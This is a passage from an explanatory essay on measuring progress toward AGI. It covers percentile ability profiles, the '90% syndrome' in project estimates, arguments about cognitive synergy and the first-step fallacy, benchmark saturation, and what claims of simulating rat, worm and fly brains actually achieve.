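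In a profile, a system might be at the 95th percentile for reasoning, the 60th for perception and the 10th for learning. Each number is a share of actual people, so it has a definite meaning that AGI points lack. Burnell and colleagues don't add the numbers up, so they need no weights between faculties and no exponent. They regard a system below the median on any faculty as having a significant weakness, however good it is elsewhere. Chojecki (2025) makes a similar proposal in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, but reports no data. Under his proposal, a system reaches a level only if its worst result in each family of tasks passes a threshold.

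Percentiles also have limits, because they give a system's rank among people and not the size of the gap. Moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile may take much less improvement than moving from the 89th to the 99th, and a system slightly better than everyone in the sample gets the same percentile as one a thousand times better. Averaging percentiles across abilities would also bring back the problems of the AGI Score.

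The sample can't include every human ability. In a sample of 1,000 people, the 99th percentile depends on the best ten, and a talent that one person in 10,000 has would be absent from about nine in ten samples of that size. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human abilities. They say that a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions. They also mention a stronger test, beating the best person in the sample on every faculty, but the uncertainty in a maximum score is difficult to estimate.

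Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on every faculty can match at least half of the sample, but this is true only for each faculty separately. A system just above the median on all ten would lose to a great many people on at least one faculty, since few people are below the median on all ten. Few people are above the median on all ten either, so this profile is more demanding than "as good as a typical adult" suggests.

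The framework still leaves an averaging problem within each ability. Memory, for instance, includes facts, personal events, skills and remembering to do things later, and testers have to combine these into one score before they can compute a percentile. Burnell and colleagues mention simple aggregation and more sophisticated statistical models, but don't choose between them. Fourati's three figures for GPT-5's reasoning, 70%, 19% and 5%, show how much the score can depend on that choice.

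DeepMind's researchers also leave the treatment of tools partly open. They want to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, and care about what it can do rather than how it does it. But looking up a historical date on the internet demonstrates search rather than memory. At a minimum, they require that the people in the sample get the same tools. Hendrycks and colleagues treat search and very long inputs as workarounds that hide a weakness, so an AI system that keeps good notes could do well on DeepMind's memory tasks and still get few points for memory storage under the Hendrycks scoring.

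Burnell and colleagues expect that a system will struggle with long tasks if it can't plan, but they say researchers have yet to demonstrate such links between weak faculties and practical work. Companies would still have to test a system on the job they want it to do.

The paper profiles only hypothetical AI systems and reports no results for real ones. Many of the necessary tests didn't exist when it came out. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entries closed on 16 April 2026, and the organisers promised results for 1 June. Before anyone could use the winning tests to rank a system against people, a large, representative sample of adults would have to take them.

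## Why finished parts do not show how much work remains

Even a complete profile of an AI system would describe only what the system can already do. Premise 3 of the argument against progress percentages is that someone must know the remaining work well enough to measure it. Project managers have the same problem on a smaller scale, and researchers have studied their mistakes.

### Percent complete in ordinary projects

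A manager who calls a project 80% complete has divided the work done by the total work. The total comes from a list of tasks, so the percentage is only as accurate as the list. Modern Analyst, a website for business analysts, describes a common failure in which a team finishes 90% of the tasks it first thought of and then discovers a lot more work.

Researchers call this pattern the "90% syndrome". In *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome*, Ford and Sterman (2003) describe a typical case as a project that reaches about 90% completion on schedule, then stalls and takes about twice as long as planned. They studied two computer chip design projects, code-named Rattlesnake and Python.

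| Project | Planned length | Apparently complete at the deadline | Actual length | Share of actual time used by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rattlesnake | 34 weeks | 79% | 81 weeks | 42% |
| Python | 39 weeks | 73% | 69 weeks | 57% |

Rattlesnake's managers had planned for a single pass from definition to production, but tests of the prototype revealed major problems. The engineers went back to the design, and tests of the second prototype found more problems. Some of the 79% was work the engineers would have to do again. In Ford and Sterman's simulation of such a project, corrections raised the total effort to 1.55 times the original scope. A team that had done every task once and corrected nothing could therefore report that it was 100% finished when it had done about 65% of the work (1/1.55).

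The syndrome is also common in software. *Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management* (Abdel-Hamid, 1988) used a simulation of a NASA software project to trace the problem to two factors acting together. The managers underestimated the job, and they measured progress imprecisely because they couldn't clearly see the state of the work.

Unlike AGI researchers, the chip engineers were building something that other people had finished before, and a prototype that passed its tests would show that their design worked. Their percentages were wrong but not meaningless, because after week 81 anyone could work out the true fraction. So the 90% syndrome is a reason to call a fraction unknown, but not ill-defined.

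*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) describes a 2009 workshop whose participants set out to draw a roadmap to AGI but found they had neither a clear starting point nor an agreed target. They eventually borrowed both from child development, starting at birth and ending at adulthood. They also adopted a list of twelve requirements for a general system. The researchers who wrote the list had warned that a design that meets some of the requirements may not extend to the others while still meeting the first ones. A team that had met nine of the twelve might therefore have to abandon its design, so meeting nine wouldn't mean that 75% of the work was done.

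### Ten components that work together

Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, tried to explain why researchers can't agree on a test for being 25%, 50% or 75% of the way to AGI. They thought the finish was easier to test than the middle. A robot could enrol at a university, for example, and try to graduate under the same rules as everyone else. Their explanation has four steps:

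1. Human-level general intelligence depends on many components working together.
2. If a few components are missing, the system loses most of its ability instead of a proportional share.
3. For any single task, someone can build a special-purpose program that is much simpler than the incomplete general system and does the task better.
4. So on any test of intermediate progress, the special-purpose program will outscore the system that is closer to AGI.

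They call the dependence on interaction *cognitive synergy*. To illustrate it, they imagine that AGI needs ten components. A system with all ten has human-level intelligence, one with eight is dramatically impaired, and one with six or seven may be able to do hardly anything.

A simple model shows how 80% of the components could produce much less than 80% of the ability. Suppose that each task needs $k$ of the ten components, that every combination of $k$ components is equally common, and that a task fails if any component it needs is missing. A system with $m$ components can then do this share of tasks:

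$$\binom{m}{k} \Big/ \binom{10}{k}$$

Here $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ things from $m$.

| Components in place | Tasks need 1 component | Tasks need 2 | Tasks need 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 8 | 80% | 62% | 22% |
| 7 | 70% | 47% | 8% |
| 6 | 60% | 33% | 2% |

If general intelligence had ten components and each task needed five of them, with every set of five equally common, a system with eight components would have 80% of the parts but could do only 22% of the tasks. In a real system, a missing component may only make a task harder, not impossible. Neither percentage measures how hard the last two components are to build.

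Goertzel and Wigmore support their claim about special-purpose programs by arguing that a component that has to work with nine others needs flexibility that a stand-alone program doesn't. They had found this in their own work on OpenCog, an unfinished general system. That experience is also a reason for caution, because their argument implies that OpenCog's lack of impressive results needn't count against it. They anticipated this suspicion and wrote that they would love to have a rigorous test. But a project that was making no progress would also have unimpressive results, and their argument provides no way to distinguish it from one that was progressing.

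They also suspect that there are many routes to AGI, one of which might need only seven components. If so, premise 3 can support a stronger conclusion than that the fraction is unknown. A team with five components that fit both designs would be 50% of the way along the ten-component route and 71% of the way along the seven-component one, and nothing about its present system would determine which figure was right. Once some team had succeeded, a historian could measure the route it took, but this wouldn't show that the other route was longer or shorter than people had thought.

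### The four sample tests in 2026

Goertzel and Wigmore listed four practical tests. Each one seemed like the crux of AGI to some researchers, while others thought a narrow program could probably game it.

Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed the coffee test, in which a robot must go into an ordinary American house and work out how to make coffee. It has to find the coffee and the machine and understand the buttons. No robot appears to have passed, though several now do related jobs.

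Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that the Californian company Figure tested a humanoid robot in 30 homes it had never seen, where it had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. Figure says the robot completed 56% of whole tasks, while a comparable model without pretraining on human behaviour completed 9%. Independent reviewers hadn't checked these results. Spider's Web's *Apple umieścił Maca Mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (2026) reports that Apple's HALO system, which learned in 1,000 virtual homes, succeeded 91% of the time in unfamiliar real interiors.

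In another project, GPT-6 Astra directed a humanoid robot in an unfamiliar laboratory kitchen. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf*, the robot gathered up bags of coffee and threw away spoiled milk, but neither of its two tasks was to make a drink. It stood still while Astra worked out each move, and its finger motors overheated in longer use. In a separate test mentioned in the article, Astra used two robot arms to put a red block in a bowl and succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts, but it succeeded in only 2 of 20 at a harder task.

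Household jobs are difficult partly because every step has to work. A robot that gets each step of a five-step job right nine times in ten finishes the job only 59% of the time. Memory is another problem. In WFTV's *Home robots still struggle with real-world navigation and tasks*, Alper Canberk of Sunday Robotics explains that a robot carrying a plate to the dishwasher has to remember the layout of the home after the rooms leave its camera's view. In December, *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) still counted folding a single towel among the trickiest tasks for robots.

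AI systems have done much better at understanding stories, at least written ones. GPT-5 earned full marks for reading and writing on the AGI Score in 2025. The test also allows stories on video, but there is less evidence of how well AI systems understand those.

The third test is to pass the elementary school reading curriculum, which includes picture books. No one seems to have published an attempt at the whole curriculum. The written part should be easy for current models, but the pictures may be harder because vision was one of GPT-5's weaker abilities. Newer models may do better.

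The last test is to learn an arbitrary video game from experience, with or without instructions. In 2015, Google DeepMind published a program that learned dozens of Atari games from the screen and the score, but it needed a separately trained network for each game. Astra is more general, as its results on ARC-AGI-3 showed, but those small puzzles don't cover every game a person could learn.

Today's systems do well on much of the reading and game-playing that some people in 2011 thought only a system near AGI could manage. Either those people overrated the tests or today's systems really are near AGI, and the test results can't show which. Scoring AI at three out of four would also mean treating the picture-book task and the stranger's-kitchen task as equal amounts of work.

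### Do large language models refute the argument?

Large language models are a serious problem for Goertzel and Wigmore's account, under which an incomplete general system should be nearly useless and a simpler program should beat it at any given task. GPT-5 was useful for paid work even though it lacked memory storage, and it improved on GPT-4 in many abilities at once. General models now translate, summarise and solve mathematics problems better than most programs built for only one of those tasks. Some special-purpose programs are still better, such as chess engines, which easily beat language models at chess.

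The history of text prediction is also a problem for the argument. A reader, Josh Jordan, asked Goertzel why the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress text, wasn't a good measure of progress. Goertzel replied that the best way to make small gains was to tweak the probability models inside existing compressors, which in his opinion wouldn't lead anywhere interesting. But predicting text well and compressing it well are nearly the same problem, and developers built large language models by training networks to predict text. Better probability models of text turned out to be the most productive route to general abilities found so far.

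A defender of the argument can say that language models are narrow programs with a very broad range, not incomplete AGIs, and that they will never acquire the missing abilities. That could be true, but then nobody can point to an incomplete AGI that the tests underrate, so the argument no longer explains why tests fail to detect progress. A better defence is to limit the argument to tasks that need several abilities, all of them still weak, such as housework, where adding one good component may produce little visible improvement. For work on a computer, a system can be very useful with major parts missing, as language models are.

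The components are also hard to count. Laird, Wray and colleagues observe in *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems* that when capabilities interact, researchers often can't identify which parts of a system are responsible for which behaviour. This is even harder in a language model, where grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning all come from the same network, so nobody can inspect the model and count how many components are in place.

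In 2011, some of Goertzel's colleagues replied that researchers could simply use more tests. Russell Wallace argued that general intelligence means doing well at many different tasks, so only a compound test could measure it. Tim Tyler suggested having a machine generate the tasks. Goertzel answered that somebody would have to decide how much each task counts, and different AGIs would rank first under different weightings.

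The weights matter more for measuring how much progress has happened than for showing that it has happened. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities in the AGI Score, so no weighting can give it a lower overall score. But its gain could range from zero, if only memory storage counted, to 70 percentage points, if only reasoning did.

Goertzel's second objection to averaging was that a collection of specialised programs would beat a general system at a set of known tasks until the general system was quite advanced. He therefore proposed giving systems very different tasks, without announcing them in advance, and watching the systems learn. He predicted that AGI programs would do very poorly on such a test until they reached a critical level of completeness, then improve sharply, and then progress steadily.

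Three years later, in a survey of AGI research, Goertzel (2014) still described measures of partial progress as "controversial and problematic". Actual progress looks more gradual than the predicted jump, but most published scores don't test the prediction fairly because developers have often had the chance to train on similar tasks. If the jump has already happened, we should now be in the period of steady progress, when partial progress is easier to measure.

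### First steps that led somewhere

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called the mistake of treating an early success as a known fraction of the whole the *first-step fallacy*. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) finds it in descriptions of the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3, all of which people hailed as steps toward more general AI.

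Bar-Hillel said that getting a computer to do something a little is much easier than then getting it to do the thing well. On this view, AI has covered some fraction of the distance, but people overestimate that fraction. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of early AI, thought Bar-Hillel was too generous. Dreyfus argued that we can't call a success a step toward a goal unless we have reason to believe that more steps of the same kind would get there. If they wouldn't, the success doesn't represent any fraction of the distance.

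Dreyfus quoted his brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the Moon. Measured by height, a monkey at the top of a 20-metre tree has covered about 0.000005% of the 384,400 kilometres to the Moon. This figure is well-defined but useless as a measure of remaining work, because climbing taller trees is not a way to reach the Moon.

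However, some early steps in AI did lead to later progress. In 1958, the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simple neural network, to lead to a machine that could walk, talk and be conscious. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in a 1969 book that perceptrons could solve only very limited kinds of problems. An informed reader in 1970 might well have called the perceptron a dead end, but Mitchell describes it as a rudimentary precursor of the deep neural networks behind modern AI. GPT-3, one of her examples of the fallacy, also looks more like a real step now than it did in 2021, since GPT-4 and GPT-5 came from the same line of work. Whether it was a step toward *AGI* depends on whether that line of work eventually produces AGI.

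Machine translation is a more complicated case. In *The Future of Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1962) called complete automation "wholly utopian" because translators use background knowledge to resolve ambiguities, and he thought computers could never have a counterpart of that knowledge. For instance, a physicist usually knows whether the protons in "slow neutrons and protons" are slow too. More than three decades later, Macklovitch (1995) judged that Bar-Hillel's predictions had largely come true. They are hard to defend today, because language models pick up a great deal of background knowledge from text and translate well between many languages.

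But Bar-Hillel was right about the approach he was criticising. Researchers of his time were improving mechanical dictionaries and rules of grammar, and he thought the field had reached an impasse that only a radical change was likely to end. That change came when researchers began training programs on huge collections of text. Counting dictionary entries in 1962 would have measured progress on an approach that researchers later abandoned.

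### What a finished benchmark shows

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, was saturated within 14 months. The best score was about 5% at launch in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

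The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected set with 43 problems instead of 50, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections could explain some of the rise from 5% to 97.6%, but not most of it.

The original 5% would have been a poor guide to the remaining time. An early program called Logic Theorist proved theorems in logic in 1956. If the first 5% of the work took the next 69 years, the constant-speed formula from Hanson's survey would put the other 95% at about 1,300 more years.

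The low starting score mostly reflected how Epoch had chosen the problems. Benchmark designers want questions that leading AI systems can't yet answer, so scores on a new benchmark usually start near zero however capable the systems are. If Epoch released a harder tier tomorrow and Astra scored 5% on it, Astra would be as capable as before, and mathematics would be no further from completion.

Provided that the answers hadn't leaked into its training, Astra showed by saturating Tier 4 that it can solve problems of that kind under those conditions, and anyone who said in 2025 that language models never would was wrong. But the result didn't settle whether Astra was AGI, because mathematics was only one of the abilities in dispute.

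A benchmark's name can make a result sound broader than it is. Mitchell pointed out in 2021 that machines had outscored people on tests called "reading comprehension" and "general language understanding". The tests covered only limited versions of those abilities, and some machines had succeeded by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the questions. This criticism applies less to Tier 4, which has a narrower name and much harder questions. But somebody else has still chosen its problems, stated them precisely and supplied checkable answers, and much paid work doesn't come in that form.

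## What it means to have simulated a rat brain

Claims about simulated brains can sound broader than they are, just as the names of benchmarks can. People use the phrase "simulated a rat brain" for at least four different achievements:

1. Size: a computer ran a network with as many neurons as a rat's brain, or did as much computation as the brain is thought to do.
2. Anatomy: researchers built a model from measurements of rat tissue.
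3. Emulation: a model reproduces the internal dynamics of a rat's brain.
4. Ability: a machine can do what a rat does, by any means.

A network of 200 million model neurons wired at random would match a rat brain only in size. A careful model of one cubic millimetre of rat cortex has the anatomy but not the size. A robot could forage, learn mazes and avoid cats using software that is nothing like a brain. An accurate emulation without a body would have the right dynamics but couldn't run through a maze. Emulation is the least independent of the four, because the usual criteria for whole-brain emulation require nearly every neuron and the real wiring. In principle, though, someone might capture the same dynamics with fewer units, or work them out from recordings without a wiring map.

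### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, distinguish a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those results at some chosen level of detail. They give a formal version. Suppose a system has an internal state $x$, inputs $I$ and outputs $O$, and

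$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

Here $f$ turns each state into the next and $g$ turns the state into an output. A model with its own rules $F$ and $G$ simulates the system if, when it starts in a matching state and receives the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system if $F$ is also the same rule as $f$, apart from a relabelling of the states.

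A digital clock simulates a mechanical clock because both show the same time. A software model of every gear emulates the mechanical clock. Removing the same gear from the mechanical clock and the software model stops both, but the digital clock has no gear to remove. Researchers can run a similar test on brains by silencing the same neurons in an animal and in a model. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, want tests of progress in brain emulation to include such interventions.

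Their own example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if we asked it about a childhood memory the diary never mentioned, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that there was none.

Even with these definitions, people use the words inconsistently. Max Schons, a physician who led the 2025 report, told the Allen Institute, a research non-profit, that large language models are "in a sense" brain simulators. But in *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons says they are not, because their architecture differs from a brain's. Under the formal definition, architecture doesn't matter, so a language model simulates a person to the extent that its outputs match the person's.

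The strict definition is also too strict for brains. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences between the model and the original grow until the two behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors must be smaller than the brain's random noise, so that the model does something the original might have done.

### The 2008 and 2025 criteria

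Sandberg and Bostrom thought whole-brain emulation had an advantage over AI because it appeared to have a well-defined goal, whereas AI lacked "any clear metric of how far we are from success". But their roadmap contains several possible goals, because it has eleven levels of detail and a separate list of success criteria.

At level 1, a model processes information like classic AI, without neurons. Level 2 represents brain regions and the connections between them, and level 3 tracks the average activity of groups of neurons. Level 4 tracks individual neurons and their spikes, the brief electrical pulses they send each other. Level 5 adds voltages, currents and ion channels in different parts of each cell. Level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals, and level 7 adds proteins and gene activity. Levels 8 to 10 cover protein complexes and single molecules, and level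 11 is quantum physics. In an informal poll at the workshop behind the roadmap, most participants thought an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought level 8 or 9 might be necessary at first.

| Success criterion | What researchers would have achieved |
|---|---|
| 1a. Parts list | An inventory of all the components of a given size and how they interact |
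| 1b. Complete scan | A detailed three-dimensional scan of a brain |
| 2. Brain database | A combination of the two that records every component of that brain |
| 3. Functional emulation | A model that produces basic activity typical of the species, such as sleeping and waking states |
| 4. Species-generic emulation | The species' full range of behaviour and learning |
| 5. Individual emulation | Activity characteristic of one brain, so that people who know the animal could recognise it |
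| 6a–c. Person, mind, identity | A model that can fill a social role, has experiences, or continues the original individual |

Sandberg and Bostrom say that meeting any of the first three criteria on the list would be an important milestone but not a successful emulation. The criteria are ordered, but there is no reason to think that each step is as large as the last.

The right level of detail depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Software that emulates an old computer can ignore the electrons in the computer's chips, because they affect the calculation only through the ones and zeros. If brains have a similar cut-off, a model can leave out everything below it. If brains, like turbulent fluids, have no cut-off, even the smallest events can change the large-scale behaviour, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole-brain emulation would then be infeasible. The goal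 is well-defined once someone has chosen a level and a criterion, but perhaps no practical level can meet the criterion.

The 2025 report sets a minimum. According to the web edition by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a minimal brain emulation must:

- include approximately all the neurons
- follow an accurate map of the connections between them
- distinguish different types of cell
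- use at least point neurons, which treat each cell as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires when they reach a threshold
- run on the timescale of spikes

The web edition defines "whole brain" as at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. The October 2025 edition required only 90% of the neurons.

A model that meets this minimum isn't necessarily accurate. Zanichelli and colleagues say accuracy should be tested separately, by comparing the model's predictions with the animal. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons sets a higher standard for a "biologically faithful" emulation, which also needs neurons with many compartments, connections that grow and disappear, interacting neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that change how groups of neurons respond) and a virtual body. On the 2008 roadmap's scale, the minimum is roughly level 4 and the higher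 standard is around level 5 or 6. A model could meet the 2025 minimum and still fail the roadmap's third success criterion because it never produces anything like sleep or waking.

### Networks as large as a brain

Matching a brain's size is the easiest of the four achievements. IBM's C2 simulator ran what *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) calls a rat-scale brain, with 57.76 million neurons and 8,000 connections (synapses) per neuron. It needed 65 seconds to simulate one second of activity. But according to Schons, a mouse has about 70 million neurons and a rat has roughly three times as many, or about 210 million, so IBM's network had just over a quarter of a rat's neurons. The label makes more sense for the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which contains a minority of a rat's neurons.

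In 2009, IBM announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex, with 1.617 billion neurons. It used 147,456 processors and ran about 643 times slower than real time per hertz of average firing rate. *Digital Twin Brain* lists 0.887 trillion synapses for it, probably because of a misplaced decimal point, since the title of IBM's paper gives $10^{13}$, or ten trillion.

The neuroscientist Henry Markram, who led the rival Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, called the claim a hoax in an open letter to IBM and said the network wasn't close to even an ant's brain in complexity. His main complaint was that IBM had used point neurons, which have no branches and none of the detailed chemistry of real cells. This is a valid objection to calling the network an emulation, and the network also lacked a map of any cat's wiring. IBM did run more than a billion model neurons, so "cat-scale" was defensible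 as a claim about size and computing, but readers could easily take the word "cat" as a claim about the other three achievements.

Today's largest simulations show that size alone is little evidence of having simulated a brain. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a Chinese supercomputer, enough neurons for about 400 rats. It used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to estimate how many neurons each small block of the brain contains and how strongly the blocks are connected. Within those constraints, the program draws the individual connections at random, and they never change.

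Whenever a neuron fires, the program recreates that neuron's connections, with their strengths and delays, by restarting a random-number generator from the same seed, so it doesn't have to store them. In a smaller test, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. The method works only because the wiring is random. The map of a real brain would have to be stored, since no known seed would reproduce it.

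Feng and colleagues plot the firing of 5,638 neurons under "normal" and "epileptic" settings and interpret the epileptic pattern as a loss of coordination between excitatory and inhibitory neurons. A plausible pattern in so few neurons is little evidence that the other 86 billion behave like a brain.

An earlier simulation at Fudan University in Shanghai also had 86 billion neurons, with wiring estimated from an MRI scan of the lead researcher, Jianfeng Feng. It had only about 600 synapses per neuron, which Schons puts at a fifth to a tenth of the real number. It took ten hours to simulate five minutes on 14,012 graphics processors. The researchers converted the simulated spikes into a predicted brain scan and found moderate correlations with Feng's real scans. That is a better test than inspecting firing patterns, but a scan averages the activity of tens of thousands of neurons in each cubic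 millimetre, so very different wiring could produce similar results.

### Models built from rodent tissue

Markram's own project, Blue Brain, launched in 2005 and started from anatomy. In 2009 he told a TED audience that researchers could build a human brain within ten years. At one stage, the project planned to have a cellular model of a whole rat brain in 2014. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which took over related goals in 2013, received roughly €1 billion over a decade. Schons says that several of Blue Brain's original goals "proved harder to reach than expected".

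In 2015, Blue Brain published a model of a small piece of cortex from a two-week-old rat, in an area that processes touch. It had 31,346 neurons of 55 shapes, according to *Impact of higher order network structure on emergent cortical activity*, a later study that used the model. That is about 0.015% of the neurons in a rat's brain. The model neurons had realistic branches, and a program worked out the connections from the places where branches came close together, then adjusted them to fit other measurements. The model didn't copy any one rat's wiring. *Cliques of Neurons Bound into Cavities Provide a Missing Link* describes versions that used cell densities and layer heights from five animals, and others that used averages.

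Blue Brain's defenders could fairly say that the project aimed to fill in a dense circuit from sparse data, since nobody had a complete wiring map. The project later scaled its method up to about 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex, and two long papers on the model's anatomy and physiology appeared in January 2026 (Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues (2026), *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)*, and Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026), *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)*). Schons describes 4.2 million neurons as less than 10% of a rat's brain, but by his own neuron counts it's 2%.

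*Computational modeling reveals biological mechanisms underlying the whisker flick EEG* reports a useful test of the larger model. When researchers simulated the flick of a whisker in a part with about 210,000 neurons, the firing of its different layers closely matched recordings from living animals. The study also used a second version of the circuit with somewhat different wiring. Using two versions makes sense when nobody knows the true connections, but at most one could match those of a particular rat.

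The most detailed large model of a rodent's cortex is a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, which the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers announced in November 2025. It has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions. It ran on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, and used the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections. The model divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments and tracks voltages along the neuron's branches. This detail puts it at about level 5 of the 2008 roadmap, compared with level 4 for CerebroSim, which has nearly 10,000 times as many neurons.

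Anton Arkhipov, a co-author of the 2025 report, told GeekWire (2025) that getting a model to run, even on a machine like Fugaku, doesn't make it complete or accurate. The announcement called this model a virtual copy of the cortex, but its connections don't change with experience, it has no neuromodulators, and its sensory inputs aren't very detailed. It also covers only the cortex, which has about 10 million of the mouse's 70 million neurons. Simulating one second took up to 32 seconds, which Arkhipov considered impressive because much smaller models with this much detail often run thousands of times slower than real time. He thinks a model of a whole monkey brain could fit on the same machine, but says that making it realistic would require far more experimental data.

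### A rat's movements without a rat's brain

The 2024 virtual rodent project started from behaviour instead. Diego Aldarondo and colleagues at Harvard and Google DeepMind recorded freely moving rats and reconstructed their movements in three dimensions. They then used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to teach an artificial neural network to move a simulated rat body in the same way. The body has realistic joints and weight, but the network's wiring is not based on a rat's brain.

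The network's activity also predicted recordings from two areas of real rats' brains that help control movement, and did so better than any feature of the rats' movements. This is evidence that the network and the brain solve a similar control problem in partly similar ways. It doesn't make the network an emulation, because two systems can produce correlated signals by following different rules. The network's ability is also limited to moving like a rat, which doesn't include finding food, remembering where a predator lives or raising young.

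### The worm and the fly

Emulation should be easiest in the smallest brains. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. Critics of brain emulation often point out that if a complete map were enough, someone would have built a digital worm long ago.

Researchers have tried to simulate a worm from its wiring diagram. OpenWorm, a project of the 2010s, combined the wiring with models of ion channels and the worm's body. In a newer model, BAAIWorm, the simulated worm senses chemicals and crawls toward them. Schons says that the simulated worms' behaviour is limited and often inaccurate, and he blames missing data. The diagram shows which neurons are connected, but not how strongly each connection acts or how each cell responds. To find that out, researchers need to record the neurons at work. The best recordings cover about half the neurons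 in worms that can't move. They cover less than a third in worms that can, because a crawling worm swings and twists too much for current software to follow. Simulating the neurons was never the obstacle, since a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple ones.

This is a reasonable explanation of the failure so far. But it also implies that the wiring diagram was a much smaller part of the job than many people had assumed, and nobody knew in 1986 how much smaller.

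A fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons. In 2024, soon after researchers finished mapping the wiring of a female fly's brain, Philip Shiu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley published a model based on the map. They used simple point neurons and gave each connection a strength and a sign, exciting or inhibiting. When they activated the model's sugar-tasting neurons, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding. The firing matched real flies reasonably well, and the model also reproduced a circuit for grooming.

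Whether the model counts as a whole-brain model depends on how the criterion is worded. According to Schons's guide, it has over 127,000 neurons, or about 91% of the brain, so it qualifies under the 90% threshold of October 2025 but not under the later 95% one. It also comes close to the other minimum requirements, with real wiring, point neurons and spikes. But most of the virtual brain was silent so that it wouldn't interfere with the feeding response, and the model couldn't fly, learn or court a mate.

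In 2026, a start-up called Eon Systems connected the 2024 brain model to a simulated body and presented the resulting virtual fly, which walked, groomed and fed, as an embodied whole-brain emulation. Shiu, a co-author of the 2025 report, owns shares in the company. Critics objected that the brain model only selected an action and that separate control software moved the legs. The circuits that coordinate a fly's legs are in its nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, which the map of the female brain doesn't include. If the control software can produce walking by itself, a video of walking is weak evidence about the brain model. A better test would be to silence the same neurons in the model and in living flies and see whether both lose the same movements.

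The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish in three to eight years. That estimate would make little sense if Eon had already emulated the fly.

| Case | Size | Anatomy | Emulation | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's rat-scale network | About 27% of a rat's neurons | Loose | No | None |
| IBM's cat-scale network, 2009 | On the scale of a cat's cortex | Loose | No | None |
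| CerebroSim, 2026 | All of a human's neurons | Random wiring, based on MRI statistics | No | None |
| Blue Brain, 2015 | 0.015% of a rat's neurons | Detailed cells, inferred wiring | No | None |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | About 13% of a mouse's neurons | Detailed cells, inferred wiring | No | None |
| Virtual rodent, 2024 | No attempt to match | Body only | No | Moves like a rat |
| Worm models | Up to the whole nervous system | Real wiring | Not an accurate one | Crawls, often inaccurately |
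| Fly model, 2024 | About 91% of a fly's brain | Real wiring | Close to the 2025 minimum | None, as it has no body |
| Eon's fly, 2026 | Same brain model | Same wiring | Same | Walks and grooms, with separate control software |

No row shows full success in every column. The three rows about rats succeed or fail for different reasons, so the share of a rat brain that anyone has simulated could be given as 27%, 0.015% or zero.

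### Has AI reached the level of a rat?

Someone interested only in ability could ignore neurons and test the machine's behaviour. Schons favours an "embodied Turing test", which a virtual animal passes if observers can't tell its behaviour from recordings of a real one. All current brain models fail it. This test is too strict for measuring ability alone, because a robot that found food better than any rat would fail if its tail moved oddly.

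The Animal-AI environment is closer to a test of ability. It's a virtual arena with walls, ramps, see-through barriers and food, and its tasks come from experiments on animal cognition. In one, food rolls behind a screen, and the player has to remember that it's still there. In a 2019 competition, the organisers let developers practise in the arena but kept the test tasks secret. The best programs could fetch visible food but did badly on tasks that required remembering hidden objects or working out a detour.

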